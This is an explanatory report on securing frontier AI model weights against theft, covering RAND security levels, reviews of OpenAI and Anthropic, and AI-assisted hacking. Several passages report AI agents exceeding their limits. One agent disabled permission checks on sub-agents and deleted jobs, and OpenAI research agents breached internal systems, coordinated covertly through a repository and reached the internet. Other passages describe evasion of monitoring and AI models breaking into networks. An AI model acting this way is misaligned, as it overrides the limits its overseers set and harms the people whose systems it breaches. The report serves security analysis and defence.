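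AI Lab Watch made a similar criticism of all three companies before Anthropic rewrote its policy, calling SL3 or SL4 "very inadequate" for powerful AI. If a rival can immediately steal a model that greatly speeds up AI research, the developer can't put much effort into safety without being overtaken. In the timing model, theft could cut a lead of many months to almost nothing.

This argument may overstate what the thief gains. AI Lab Watch itself estimates that a model that made an AI company's employees ten times faster would speed up AI progress only about threefold, because progress depends more on computing power than on labour. A rival with far fewer chips would get much less from the stolen model than its owner does, but one with similar computing power would get nearly as much, so the argument fully applies to it.

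AI Lab Watch thinks companies set low security targets because SL5 would slow their research, and a company that adopted it alone would become less competitive. It wants companies to say what security would be appropriate if they had no competitors, and to admit when they fall short of it. Anthropic's 2026 policy partly does this by publishing recommendations that the company does not promise to follow alone. AI Lab Watch would set a higher standard, requiring SL5 by the time AI makes a company's staff ten times faster. It says its views on the cost of SL5 rest on impressions from conversations with security specialists, so they are more a reason to investigate the cost than an estimate of it.

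### The December 2026 reviews

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, which is meant to stop criminal gangs but not state hackers. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the rating to two people familiar with the matter and says Reuters could not independently verify the report.

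*OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) quotes Brianna Rosen, a former US National Security Council official who has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, as saying that the two companies "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". She thinks they would have to isolate their systems from outside networks, tighten control over their suppliers and restrict what employees can access, and that these changes could slow their work on new models. She also wanted the US government to give the companies classified threat assessments and specialist help.

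Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser who also led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency (NSA), saw a mismatch between the risks the companies describe and the money they spend on security. She said they "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

The rating was more alarming because, according to Faisal, the NSA had warned two days earlier that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to the encryption that protects communications and the economy. A foreign intelligence service would want those discoveries even if it had no use for the models.

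Anthropic disputed the description of the assessments, saying that RAND had conducted them without access to its internal systems. The objection is reasonable. An outside reviewer can study published policies and talk to people who have worked at the company, but can't check whether the systems actually require a second person's approval before anyone reaches the weights. A reviewer without access might miss protections that Anthropic keeps secret, and might just as easily miss vulnerabilities.

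But it takes much less access to show that a company has not reached a security level than to show that it has, because one serious, well-documented weakness can rule a level out, while confirming it requires checking everything. The reported rating is mostly a judgment about what the companies have not achieved, which outsiders are better placed to make.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) notes that the rating applies to the companies, not to individual models. A company could in principle protect its most dangerous model better than the rest of its network, and a single rating would not show this.

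There is less public evidence about OpenAI's security than about Anthropic's. *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) reports that the security start-up Hacktron took control of two OpenAI employees' accounts in July 2026. *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) describes this as part of a bug-hunting programme. The takeover is a bad sign for a company that should be able to withstand a team of professional criminals, though control of an employee's account is not the same as access to the weights.

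Both companies seem to accept that espionage by foreign governments is a problem for them. In November, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reported that they were recruiting from US intelligence agencies.

### Anthropic's account of its own security

Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026, written with access to the company's systems, supports much of the rating. It covers February to July 2026 and has an appendix on weight security. According to rud.is, Anthropic says there that its ASL-3 protections are meant to stop criminal hackers, hacktivists and corporate spies. They are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or state attackers who combine several previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic says no frontier developer, itself included, can yet stop these attackers.

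Anthropic's statement that its own security falls short is credible because a company that sells to businesses and governments has a strong incentive to appear secure. Its statement that other developers also fall short deserves less weight, because Anthropic cannot inspect Google's or OpenAI's networks and has an interest in saying that its shortcomings are common.

Until 14 May 2025, Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from its scope. Anthropic then widened the exclusion to cover all sophisticated insiders and any state-compromised insider, and called this a minor revision. AI Lab Watch disagreed, arguing that the exclusion probably covers many employees and that a company vulnerable to many employees is also vulnerable to anyone who can hack one of them. It suspected that Anthropic made the change because it would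 soon have to meet the standard and couldn't.

That motive is a guess, but RAND's SL3 covers insiders, so a company that leaves sophisticated insiders out of scope is fairly clearly not trying to meet all of SL3. Rosen's description, "not even fully" at SL3, fits what Anthropic has published about itself, whatever access RAND had.

The appendix lists ten controls. Some correspond to measures that RAND places at SL3 or above, including two-person approval for access to the weights and limits on how fast data can leave the network. Others are a list of programs allowed to run, hardware keys for logging in, a segmented network, and hourly identity checks for staff with privileged cloud accounts. RAND introduces the limits on outgoing data at SL4, but it wanted hardware to enforce them at that level, and the ten controls do not include confidential computing, another SL4 measure. Anthropic has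 apparently adopted some higher-level protections before completing the lower level.

Readers also can't easily judge how well the ten controls work, because Anthropic redacted the caveats it attached to six of them without saying which six. They can't tell, for example, whether the egress limit covers every server that holds a copy of the weights.

Anthropic expects protecting model weights to get harder for three reasons. It keeps adding computing power from providers whose security varies, which gives attackers more places to try. It also thinks AI is improving faster than defences, so attackers will become too sophisticated for defenders to stop reliably. Finally, as Anthropic makes it harder to misuse its models through ordinary accounts or to copy them by distillation, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive.

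The defences against distillation illustrate this. Anthropic counts an attack as successful if someone collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and uses them to make another model considerably better at coding, hacking or biology. To prevent this, it shows users only a summary of the model's reasoning and has a smaller model paraphrase much of the text that the main model writes between actions. Anthropic tested these defences by training other models on the transcripts. The defences clearly reduced the gains in coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed, and they covered only Fable 5. Anthropic describes them as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get round them, a weakness that better protection of the weight file would not fix.

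### Insiders, contractors and AI agents

Noticing what insiders are doing is a large part of SL3, and Anthropic's report includes two incidents that test this ability. In its policy, Anthropic promises to reach an "eyes on everything" state, logging all critical development work and using AI to look for threats from people and AI systems inside the company. In mid-2026 it was some way from this. Its monitors checked all of some kinds of internal AI traffic but only 0.2 percent of others, and rud.is notes that the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk all happened in traffic sampled at that rate.

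In one incident, an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster of computers with very sensitive resources. Because of old, unrevised instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted many other jobs. Anthropic discovered the incident through the deletions, not its monitoring. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. The company has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the agents from skipping the checks, but its monitoring still does not cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters.

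Nobody stole anything here. Still, an agent that copied files quietly would have been harder to notice than one that deleted other people's work.

The other incident involved Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's most capable models. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to get a key to several models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the contractors used models outside their assigned work and that this access remained available for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, they could use Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous biological requests.

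Anthropic shut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and fixed the flaw the same day, but it learned about the access from an outside tip. The contractors did not reach the weights or any customer data, so the incident provides little direct evidence of how well Anthropic protects the weight file. It does show that people with few resources could get past the limits on a restricted model by going through a supplier. Such an incident is also much easier to contain than a theft of the weights, because Anthropic could cancel the key.

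A larger problem on the same platforms was that Anthropic's biological filters were off from May 2025 to April 2026 for all the outside workers who rate its models' answers. This affected about 50,000 people and roughly 133 million exchanges. The setting that disabled the filters also stopped Anthropic from recording what they would have caught. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept. Excluding deliberate safety testing, the search flagged 62, and Anthropic found no evidence of worrying misuse in them.

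As a result, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February 2026 from "very low" to "low". It explained that its earlier report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". This should make readers cautious about any company's assessment of its own security, because even an honest company can overlook a source of risk.

### What outsiders cannot check

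The blogger Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was pleasantly surprised by how much Anthropic revealed, including alarming things it did not have to disclose. He was presuming that the company had not silently left out the worst. Readers have to presume the same, and they have even less evidence about companies that publish less. Disclosure can also distort comparisons, because a company that describes its failures will look less secure than one that keeps quiet about the same failures.

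Some of the secrecy is sensible, because a published list of weaknesses would help the people a company wants to keep out. Independent researchers hold back details for similar reasons. The report behind TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* warned that spies could steal or monitor models at today's top data centres, and probably at those under construction for OpenAI's Stargate project. The full report circulated inside the White House, but the public got a redacted version and has to take some of the evidence on trust.

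Giving a trusted outsider access is a better solution. In February and March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. Anthropic's policy also provides for outside experts to review its Risk Reports. A similar inspection of weight security would settle much of the dispute over the December ratings, provided the inspectors could test the controls and see the redacted caveats. The inspection would have to be repeated, because a company's network and staff change constantly.

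Competitors, like the public, have difficulty verifying a developer's security. AI Lab Watch notes that a company cannot simply demonstrate its security level, even if it wants to, so each has reason to worry that the others are cutting corners on security. This makes it harder to build the trust that the stag hunt requires, since a rival that had paused to build SL4 would look much the same from outside as one that only said it had.

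## Why strong security takes years to build

A developer could not reach SL5 today through spending alone. In 2024 RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and that implementing all its measures would probably require help from the national security community. In August 2026 Anthropic stated that no frontier developer can yet stop sophisticated state attackers, which suggests that SL5 is still out of reach. Companies can reach the lower levels, but doing so has taken longer than the experts hoped.

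### The estimates and the record

RAND (2024) thought that developers could carry out most of its urgent recommendations within about a year if they made them a priority. These include keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, giving fewer people access and setting up a programme against insider threats. Many of the recommendations belong to SL3, so the one-year figure is the closest the report's summary comes to an estimate for that level. The summary gives no estimate for SL4. It suggests that the measures needed against the most capable states might take perhaps five years to develop and install.

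RAND's five years count from when work begins, and RAND was not sure that anyone would begin without outside pressure. Work begun in mid-2024 would end in mid-2029, so a start in December 2026 would push the end to late 2031. In a 2025 essay for the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, Nevo wrote that the United States would be years away from protecting its AI systems against hostile states even if its national security depended on it tomorrow. Nevo proposed a national effort lasting two to three years, which is shorter than RAND's five but assumes that the White House would coordinate it.

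Progress so far has not been encouraging. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a talk from February 2024, Jeffrey Ladish guessed that most AI companies were between SL2 and SL3. Ladish worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022 and now runs Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities. In *Security*, a 2025 talk, the speaker thought that most frontier developers had roughly finished SL2 and were starting on SL3. The December 2026 reviews rated OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3.

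If all three judgments are about right, the leading developers improved by less than one security level in nearly three years. The judgments are rough guesses, mostly by outsiders, and the companies had far more computers and staff to protect by the end of that period. Still, RAND's one-year estimate depended on developers making security a priority, and they mostly seem not to have done so.

### Equipment that nobody has built

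RAND's SL5 list excludes anything that would need novel research or might prove impossible. Ladish likewise thought that weight security, unlike AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), needs no new fundamental science. He called weight security one of the most tractable problems in AI safety. Most of what developers lack is equipment that engineers have not yet built but know how to approach.

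The hardest part is letting customers use a model while preventing the most capable states from stealing it. A developer can keep the weights on a completely isolated network if nobody outside needs the model. Once the model answers requests over the internet, attackers have a possible route to the weights. In 2024, RAND considered it infeasible to protect such a model from the strongest attackers. It recommended developing something like a *hardware security module*, a tamper-resistant unit that banks use to hold cryptographic keys. The unit uses a key to sign or decrypt data but never releases the key. The AI version would hold the weights, run the model and release only the answers.

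Model weights, however, are far larger than a cryptographic key. They can fill a terabyte or more, and running the model takes many processors working together, so engineers would have to seal a large, fast system instead of one small chip. Ladish compares the task to building the security chips in phones, which protect secrets even if an attacker controls the rest of the phone. He credits those chips with part of a large improvement in phone security over five to ten years. Few people expect dangerous AI capabilities to take that long to arrive.

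Confidential computing was also immature in 2024, although RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed on its importance. Nevo told 80,000 Hours that the H100, the only AI chip that supported it at the time, was not designed to resist physical attacks.

Research can shorten this part of the build more than any other, because several teams can work on the same problem and every developer can use the result. A new chip still has to be designed, manufactured and tested, so the work needs to begin well before anyone is sure it is necessary.

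### Software, suppliers and buildings

A large part of the delay comes from the sheer amount of ordinary engineering required. According to IFP, the leading companies' software can run to billions of lines of code. Much of it comes from outside the companies, and Nevo told 80,000 Hours that the software and hardware underlying machine learning are "shockingly insecure". Developers seldom audit the low-level code that controls their AI chips, and the documentation of some widely used tools warns against using them where security matters. Lahav and Nevo's *The AI Security Landscape* recounts that in early 2025 Meta announced a critical flaw in its Llama Stack software that let attackers run their own code on the server holding the model weights.

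At SL5, software should come only from the developer or an extremely reliable supplier. A developer could write its own replacements for outside tools, but their flaws may go unnoticed until an attacker finds them, whereas thousands of users have already exposed many of the flaws in a popular public tool. The developer would also have to hire more engineers, any of whom could plant a flaw. AI can speed up the repairs, but it also helps attackers.

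Suppliers can delay even a developer that has secured its own systems. Ladish gives the example of the F-35 fighter. The United States spent more than $50 billion on its intellectual property, and China stole many of the designs, partly by breaking into less secure companies on the project and using them to reach others. SL3 already calls for suppliers to be as secure as the developer. A developer can put that in a contract, but it then has to wait for cloud providers and chip makers to do the work.

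Secure data centres take even longer to build. RAND warned that SL4's hardware protections may require changes to how companies set up data centres. According to IFP's essay, no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI systems and defend them against a top-priority state operation. Nevo proposes a feasibility study, then small pilot sites that run models but do not train them, and then full-scale centres, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The pilots are meant to catch design mistakes before they become expensive, so skipping them would save time at considerable risk.

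Research can produce a better design sooner, but it does little to speed up construction. How much time it saves overall depends on which tasks have to wait for others. Suppose, hypothetically, that the secure hardware takes two years to develop, the facility then takes three years to build around it, and reorganising the staff takes 18 months alongside this work. Halving the hardware work would cut the five-year total by a year, but halving the reorganisation would save nothing because the staff would be ready before the facility either way. Starting construction a year before the hardware is finished would also save a year, if the builders can leave room for the hardware.

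RAND generally advises companies to complete one security level before investing in the next. But it says a company that has to climb several levels within a few years should start early on the higher-level measures that take longest.

Finally, the developer has to test whether the finished system works. Companies normally hire specialists to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. Ladish points out that state attackers are much better than the best of these specialists and can do things a hired tester legally cannot, such as threatening people or breaking into a supplier. A company therefore cannot test on its own whether it has reached SL5, which is one reason it would need help from intelligence agencies.

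### People and access

In 2024 Nevo told 80,000 Hours that hundreds of people could access the weights even at the companies that took security most seriously. Suppose a chief executive gives 50 employees full access and is 98 percent sure that each of them would never leak the weights. The chance that nobody leaks them is 0.98 to the 50th power, or about 36 percent, which leaves almost a two-thirds chance of a leak. At that level of trust, the company could give access to only five people if it wanted a 90 percent chance of no leak.

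Nevo calls the estimate simplistic, and it assumes that each person could leak the weights alone. If all access required two people, a leak would need at least two untrustworthy employees among the 50. The chance of that is about 26 percent, and the two would still have to find each other. Requiring two people would therefore reduce the risk a great deal, even if the company got no better at judging who is trustworthy.

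RAND's experts disagreed about how much to restrict access to model weights. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to perhaps the low tens. Others thought that such a cut was unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Engineers, model developers and researchers who study a model's internal workings all have legitimate reasons to use the weights, so a company has to give them another way to do their jobs before it removes their access.

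The law can also delay stricter vetting. SL4 calls for an advanced insider-threat programme, occasional tests of employees' integrity and checks on investors, but Ladish notes that hiring laws limit what a company can ask about candidates. IFP's essay suggests that stricter screening may need exemptions from employment law, for which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission provides a precedent. Even if a company wrote its new rules within weeks, it could wait years for permission to apply them.

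Habits may change even more slowly. Researchers at AI companies are used to discussing their work freely, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that some secret research methods can be leaked in a short conversation. Nevo told 80,000 Hours that colleagues usually have some suspicion of an insider before the insider is caught, so catching one depends a lot on whether they report it. Telling employees to report a friend isn't enough to make them comfortable doing it.

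Research does little to speed up changes in law or culture, but it can reduce how much of this change a company needs. If research produces better tools for using a model without copying it, fewer people will need full access, so fewer will need strict vetting.

### The cost in productivity

Security also slows the work it protects. RAND says SL4 requires sacrificing significantly more productivity and convenience than the lower levels do. The measures its experts expected to be most costly were also the most controversial. A researcher under strict security might wait for approval before running an experiment or installing a tool. Results might be stuck on an isolated network because nobody has checked whether they reveal part of the weights. Fewer colleagues could see the results, so teams would repeat each other's mistakes. Researchers might also be unable to use the newest model as an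 assistant, which would slow them more as AI does more of the research.

Good design can reduce some of these burdens. In one system that Nevo described to 80,000 Hours, researchers can run any code they like on a secure server, but the server sends back only 100 bits per second, which Nevo thinks is about as much as a person can take in. A chart sent as a picture would take too long, so the server sends the numbers and the researcher's computer draws the chart.

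At that rate, one person would need about 2,500 years to extract a terabyte. A hundred people pooling their allowances would need 25 years, or two and a half if a tenth of the file was enough. Researchers could keep most of their freedom, but the company would have to rebuild many of the tools they use. RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some thought the limits were extremely useful and nearly harmless to legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and very disruptive.

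Strict security could slow safety research more than capabilities research. Someone working on a new training method can often experiment with small models outside the secure network, but much safety research consists of testing the most capable model available, for example by looking for ways it could evade monitoring. Work on how a model's weights produce its behaviour may suffer most, because it can require reading large parts of those weights.

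Painter expected that some developers would need evidence of control as well as security. Measures that improve security but delay this evidence would make it harder for those developers to show control. Ladish still gives a strong reason to accept the delay. A state desperate enough to steal a model is unlikely to follow its owner's careful methods for controlling it, so safety research at an insecure company may protect people only from the company's own copy.

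Small companies, such as the firms of fewer than 30 people that Painter had heard from, have the least capacity for any of this. Anthropic's security team grew from two part-time members in 2022 to a few dozen by early 2024, according to Ladish. A firm of 30 would have to assign its entire staff to security to roughly match that team, which would leave nobody to build models.

Nobody yet has a good estimate of the total cost. Dan Lahav, who worked on the RAND report with Nevo, said in their joint talk that many AI companies worried about what SL3, SL4 or SL5 would cost them. He and Nevo had done some preliminary analysis, but he thought the trade-off with productivity still needed serious study. Without that study, companies that want to delay can easily overstate the cost, and their critics can easily understate it.

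### Who pays and who benefits

Ladish guesses that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget, though he stresses that he has no well-calibrated estimate. He thinks companies have enough reason to reach SL3, and some perhaps SL4, because their models are valuable and most companies don't want to cause a disaster. He doubts that these reasons are enough to get any company to SL5.

The developer pays for security, but much of the benefit goes to other people. In a hypothetical case, a theft would cost the developer $5 billion in lost business and the public $50 billion in harm, and spending $10 billion on better security would lower the chance of theft by 40 percentage points. On average, that spending would save the developer $2 billion and society as a whole, including the developer, $22 billion. The investment would be well worth making for society, but the developer would lose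 money on it. The same mismatch appears whenever most of the harm falls outside the company.

Developers probably have the weakest financial incentive to prevent theft by states, which requires the most expensive security. A competitor that steals a model may take the developer's customers, and a criminal may demand a ransom, but an intelligence agency that quietly uses the model for hacking may not cost the developer any sales. IFP's essay makes a similar point about sabotage: if a foreign state hides a flaw in an AI system for use in a future war, the company's peacetime profits are unaffected.

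Ladish calls AI companies' underinvestment in security a "tragedy of the commons", in which each company gains by neglecting something they all depend on. If one company spends a third of its budget on security and the others don't, it falls behind them. The public may gain little, because a state that wants a powerful model can steal a similar one from the least secure company.

Ladish concludes that reaching SL5 will take government involvement to change the incentives and supply expertise in spying and guarding. He does not want governments to do it alone, because Chinese hackers stole 22 million records from the US government's own personnel office and many of the best defensive engineers work for technology companies. He also worries about giving a government sole control of such a powerful technology. He prefers a partnership, but negotiating who controls the models could take a long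 time. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, hosts a Security Level 5 Taskforce that is working on a security standard.

### Whether a company could resist a top-priority attack

All these estimates assume that SL5 would work once built, but security specialists dispute this. One precise version of the question is whether a developer could have an 80 to 90 percent chance of keeping its weights from being stolen for two years, while still using the model, if those weights were among a leading state's three most important hacking targets of the year.

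Sceptics think an AI company could not reach SL5, RAND's highest security level, and keep its lead. A file in constant use is much harder to protect than one in a vault, and they argue that RAND's measures don't address some standard methods of espionage. They also doubt that any company would accept the isolation and supplier limits that SL5 requires. In their experience, organisations that find such requirements too painful adopt something weaker and treat it as equivalent. They think security good enough to stop a determined state would more or less shut the company down, and a rival that didn't attempt it would take the lead.

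Defenders cannot plan specifically for attack methods they have never heard of, and states have kept some methods secret for decades. Nevo told 80,000 Hours that several governments were reading information from the electromagnetic signals of electronic equipment around the time of the Second World War, but the first unclassified research on the technique appeared in 1985. Attackers also exploit individual flaws that defenders don't know about. Stuxnet, malware that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, used at least four previously unknown flaws and could spread through USB sticks into networks with no internet connection.

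Nevo thinks the most pessimistic experts slightly overstate their case, because states are known to have wanted some secrets and failed to get them. Nevo more firmly rejects the idea that standard industry practice is enough, saying that past attacks clearly disprove it. However, the historical record is a poor guide to how likely theft is to succeed, because successful thefts and successful defences often stay secret.

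The case for SL5 rests largely on having many independent layers. If an attacker has a 30 percent chance of getting through each layer, it has a 0.8 percent chance of getting through four and less than a 0.01 percent chance of getting through eight. But the layers may not be independent. If there is a 15 percent chance that a state has a secret method that defeats all of them, the risk of theft stays above 15 percent however many layers the developer adds. Using different kinds of protection, such as hardware limits, guards and two-person rules, makes such a method less likely.

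The disagreement is partly about what the developer must still be able to do with the model. In 2024, RAND agreed with the sceptics about models connected to the internet. SL5 is more plausible for an isolated model with few users, though such a model would earn much less money. New hardware might eventually allow both SL5 and wide use, but until someone builds and tests it, a developer that plans to serve millions of customers should not count on reaching SL5.

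Weaker security is still worth having because it can keep out criminals and less capable states. A leading state could still steal the model, but it would have its own reasons to keep it away from terrorists. Weaker security can also delay a theft. In the timing model, a rival that steals the weights after 18 months gains much less than one that steals them in the first week, provided the developer has used the time to make progress or to arrange for others to slow down too.

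## How AI strengthens both attackers and defenders

The measures on RAND's 2024 list stay the same, but attackers keep getting better tools, and some of the best are the AI models that the measures are supposed to protect. If a developer finishes implementing every SL3 measure in 2028, those measures may no longer stop the criminal gangs they were meant to stop.

### Why a security level can weaken

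RAND's attacker classes largely measure skilled labour. An OC3 gang of ten professionals working for, say, six months does five person-years of work, while an OC4 operation of 100 people working for a year does 100. If AI made each member of the gang twenty times as productive, it could do as much hacking as a leading state-sponsored group, which SL3 is not meant to stop.

Suppose AI doubles a hacker's output every six months. A gang of hackers would be twenty times as productive after about 26 months, so a developer that took 30 months to build SL3 would finish four months too late. If output doubled every three months, the gang would reach that level in about 13 months, and even a 15-month build would finish two months too late.

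This calculation covers only labour. A state also has eavesdropping equipment, spies, power over suppliers and access it has built up over decades. AI gives a gang none of these, so a gang probably still could not use some of the eight routes that RAND judged feasible only for OC4 and OC5. The calculation also leaves out defenders' use of AI. But SL3 is particularly exposed because it still relies on software for its critical protections, and AI is very good at finding flaws in software. SL4's hardware limits on outgoing data should hold up better, because an attacker's code cannot raise them.

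### How fast hacking ability is growing

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on *cyber ranges*, simulated company networks that a model tries to break into without human help. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a range imitating a small, weakly defended company. Less than eight months later, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, its hardest range yet. This range has stronger defences and no planted way in, so the models had to find their own. Both did so in every completed run, whereas the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

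Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing. At that price, an OC1 amateur with $1,000 could afford 20 attempts, and an OC3 gang with $1 million could afford 20,000. Attacks on real companies would cost more and fail more often, because in the test AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup mistake gave the model a head start. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is better evidence than the price because it shows how much performance changed between models on the same range.

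Most criminals cannot get the best closed models with the safeguards off, but they can strip the safeguards from open-weight models. In July AISI estimated that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the gap had broadly held. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, published Kimi's weights in November. The model roughly matched an Anthropic model from June on three new cyber ranges, though neither completed the hardest one. If the gap stays the same, criminals will be able to download a model with GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking ability by about the middle of 2027.

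People disagree about how surprising this progress is. Chris Meserole, head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, told a US House subcommittee in June 2026 that the newest models were following a long-standing trend. In early 2025 researchers predicted that the best score on a software engineering benchmark would rise from about 60 to 87 percent within a year. The leading models reached around 80 percent, and Mythos later scored 93 percent. If hacking ability is as predictable, a developer can design its security for the attackers it will face when that security is finished. But the forecast was about programming, and Meserole spoke before any model had solved Zero Energy. In December the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) called the progress "a major step change".

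The attacks the NCSC has seen outside the laboratory so far are much less sophisticated. On 24 November it reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers combined hacking software written for security testing with cheap open models or model access from illegal resellers. They were faster and more persistent, but the weaknesses they exploited were not new. A company with good basic security should still stop most of these attacks.

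An AI developer's suppliers may lack basic security measures. Meserole expects AI to have the largest effect on poorly defended targets that skilled attackers did not previously consider worth the effort. These include small operators in water, energy and healthcare, but the same reasoning applies to a small firm that labels data or maintains software for an AI company. A gang with cheap AI labour can attack all of a developer's suppliers instead of choosing one.

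### The Hacktron break-in

In July 2026, three researchers at Hacktron, a small firm in India, used Claude to take over OpenAI employees' accounts. One of the accounts gave them access to OpenAI's internal code repository, according to rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob (2026), in *Hacking OpenAI*. To prove they had access without learning anything sensitive, they submitted one harmless proposed change to the code. CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the operation took less than 72 hours.

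Plumb (2026) reports in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* that the researchers did not read OpenAI's source code or test how much further they could go. Nothing in their account suggests they reached model weights. They believed they could have reached employees' emails and internal messages, which would have helped a real thief learn where the weights were stored and who could access them.

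The three-person Hacktron team worked for three days, less time in total than RAND allows a single OC2 hacker. The team was more skilled than RAND assumes an OC2 hacker to be, but this was still a small effort against a company that the December 2026 reviews rated at or just below SL3.

Claude's contribution to the attack is open to dispute. *Claude Didn't Hack OpenAI. OpenAI's OpSec Did* (Trent, 2026) argues that people chose the target and found the way in, and that a competent security programme should have prevented the basic failures they exploited. This is largely right, but the model still mattered. Plumb reports that an older version of Claude had struggled with one difficult part of the attack. Anthropic released a stronger version while the team was working, and it completed that part in about four hours. OpenAI's defences had not changed, but an attack that had been unreliable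 now worked.

### Finding, fixing and installing

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws in their own systems before attackers do, and in 2026 they did so on a large scale. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports that the number of flaws recorded that year had passed 100,000 by mid-November. VulnCheck, a security firm, attributes most of the increase to AI.

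Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, adds that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. VulnCheck found that attackers still exploit about 1.4 percent of recorded flaws, but at that rate the number of exploited flaws doubles when the number of recorded flaws does.

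Finding a flaw does not protect anyone until someone has fixed it and the people who use the software have installed the fix. AI helps to different degrees with these three steps:

| Step | What it involves | How much AI speeds it up |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Searching code for mistakes and showing that an attacker could use them | A great deal, because many copies of a model can search at once |
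| Fixing | Confirming the report, changing the code and checking that nothing else breaks | Considerably, but the people responsible for the software usually have to review the change |
| Installing | Testing the new version, scheduling downtime and replacing equipment that cannot be updated | Least, because it depends on many separate owners and on physical equipment |

Fixes already lag far behind the discovery of flaws. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models have found in other people's software. When VulnCheck reviewed it, Anthropic had marked 217 flaws as fixed and had reported 4,866 more to the maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). About 4 percent were therefore marked as fixed. This figure may make the maintainers look slower than they are, since some of the reports were probably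 recent and the ledger may not show every fix. But many maintainers are volunteers, and they have no more time to read reports when a model sends them hundreds.

Meserole expects AI to help with this backlog by ranking the flaws, writing patches and testing them. This would move the delay to installing the patches, and the NCSC has told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave" that will address decades of neglected maintenance. In the Hacktron case, according to Trent, the developers of one piece of software involved had already corrected the flaw, but nobody had treated the correction as a security fix, and it had not reached the version that OpenAI's forum was running. OpenAI confirmed a fix for the part it controlled about 14 hours after Hacktron's report.

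Releasing fixes faster can increase the danger for people who install them late. A published patch shows which code has changed, so an attacker can work backwards to the flaw, and AI makes this quicker too. In December, the NCSC advised exposing fewer systems to the internet and installing patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

An attacker's AI agent can also be less reliable than a defender's. If an attacking agent fails 95 times out of 100, the other five attempts may be enough, but a company cannot let an agent change its live systems if one change in 20 causes an outage. This helps explain the NCSC's view, in *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026), that defenders can't use AI in the same way attackers can.

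To compensate, Anthropic and OpenAI have given selected defenders early access to their models' hacking abilities, through programmes called Project Glasswing and Trusted Access for Cyber. AISI estimates that open-weight models lag closed ones by four to seven months, which gives these defenders that much of a head start on attackers who rely on open models. The programmes will be much more useful if users have installed the fixes by the end of that period than if maintainers have yet to deal with the reported flaws.

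### The model as an insider

A developer's own models also work inside its network, where they write code, run experiments and use employees' permissions. A model that pursues the wrong goal, or that an outsider has hijacked, is therefore in much the same position as a disloyal employee. In 2026, several models got past the limits meant to contain them.

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's AI agents began with a breach of OpenAI's own systems. On 26 May, an internal research model exploited a flaw in a file repository connected to the company's test environment, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). The agents used the repository as a message board to coordinate, and later exploited another flaw in it to reach the internet.

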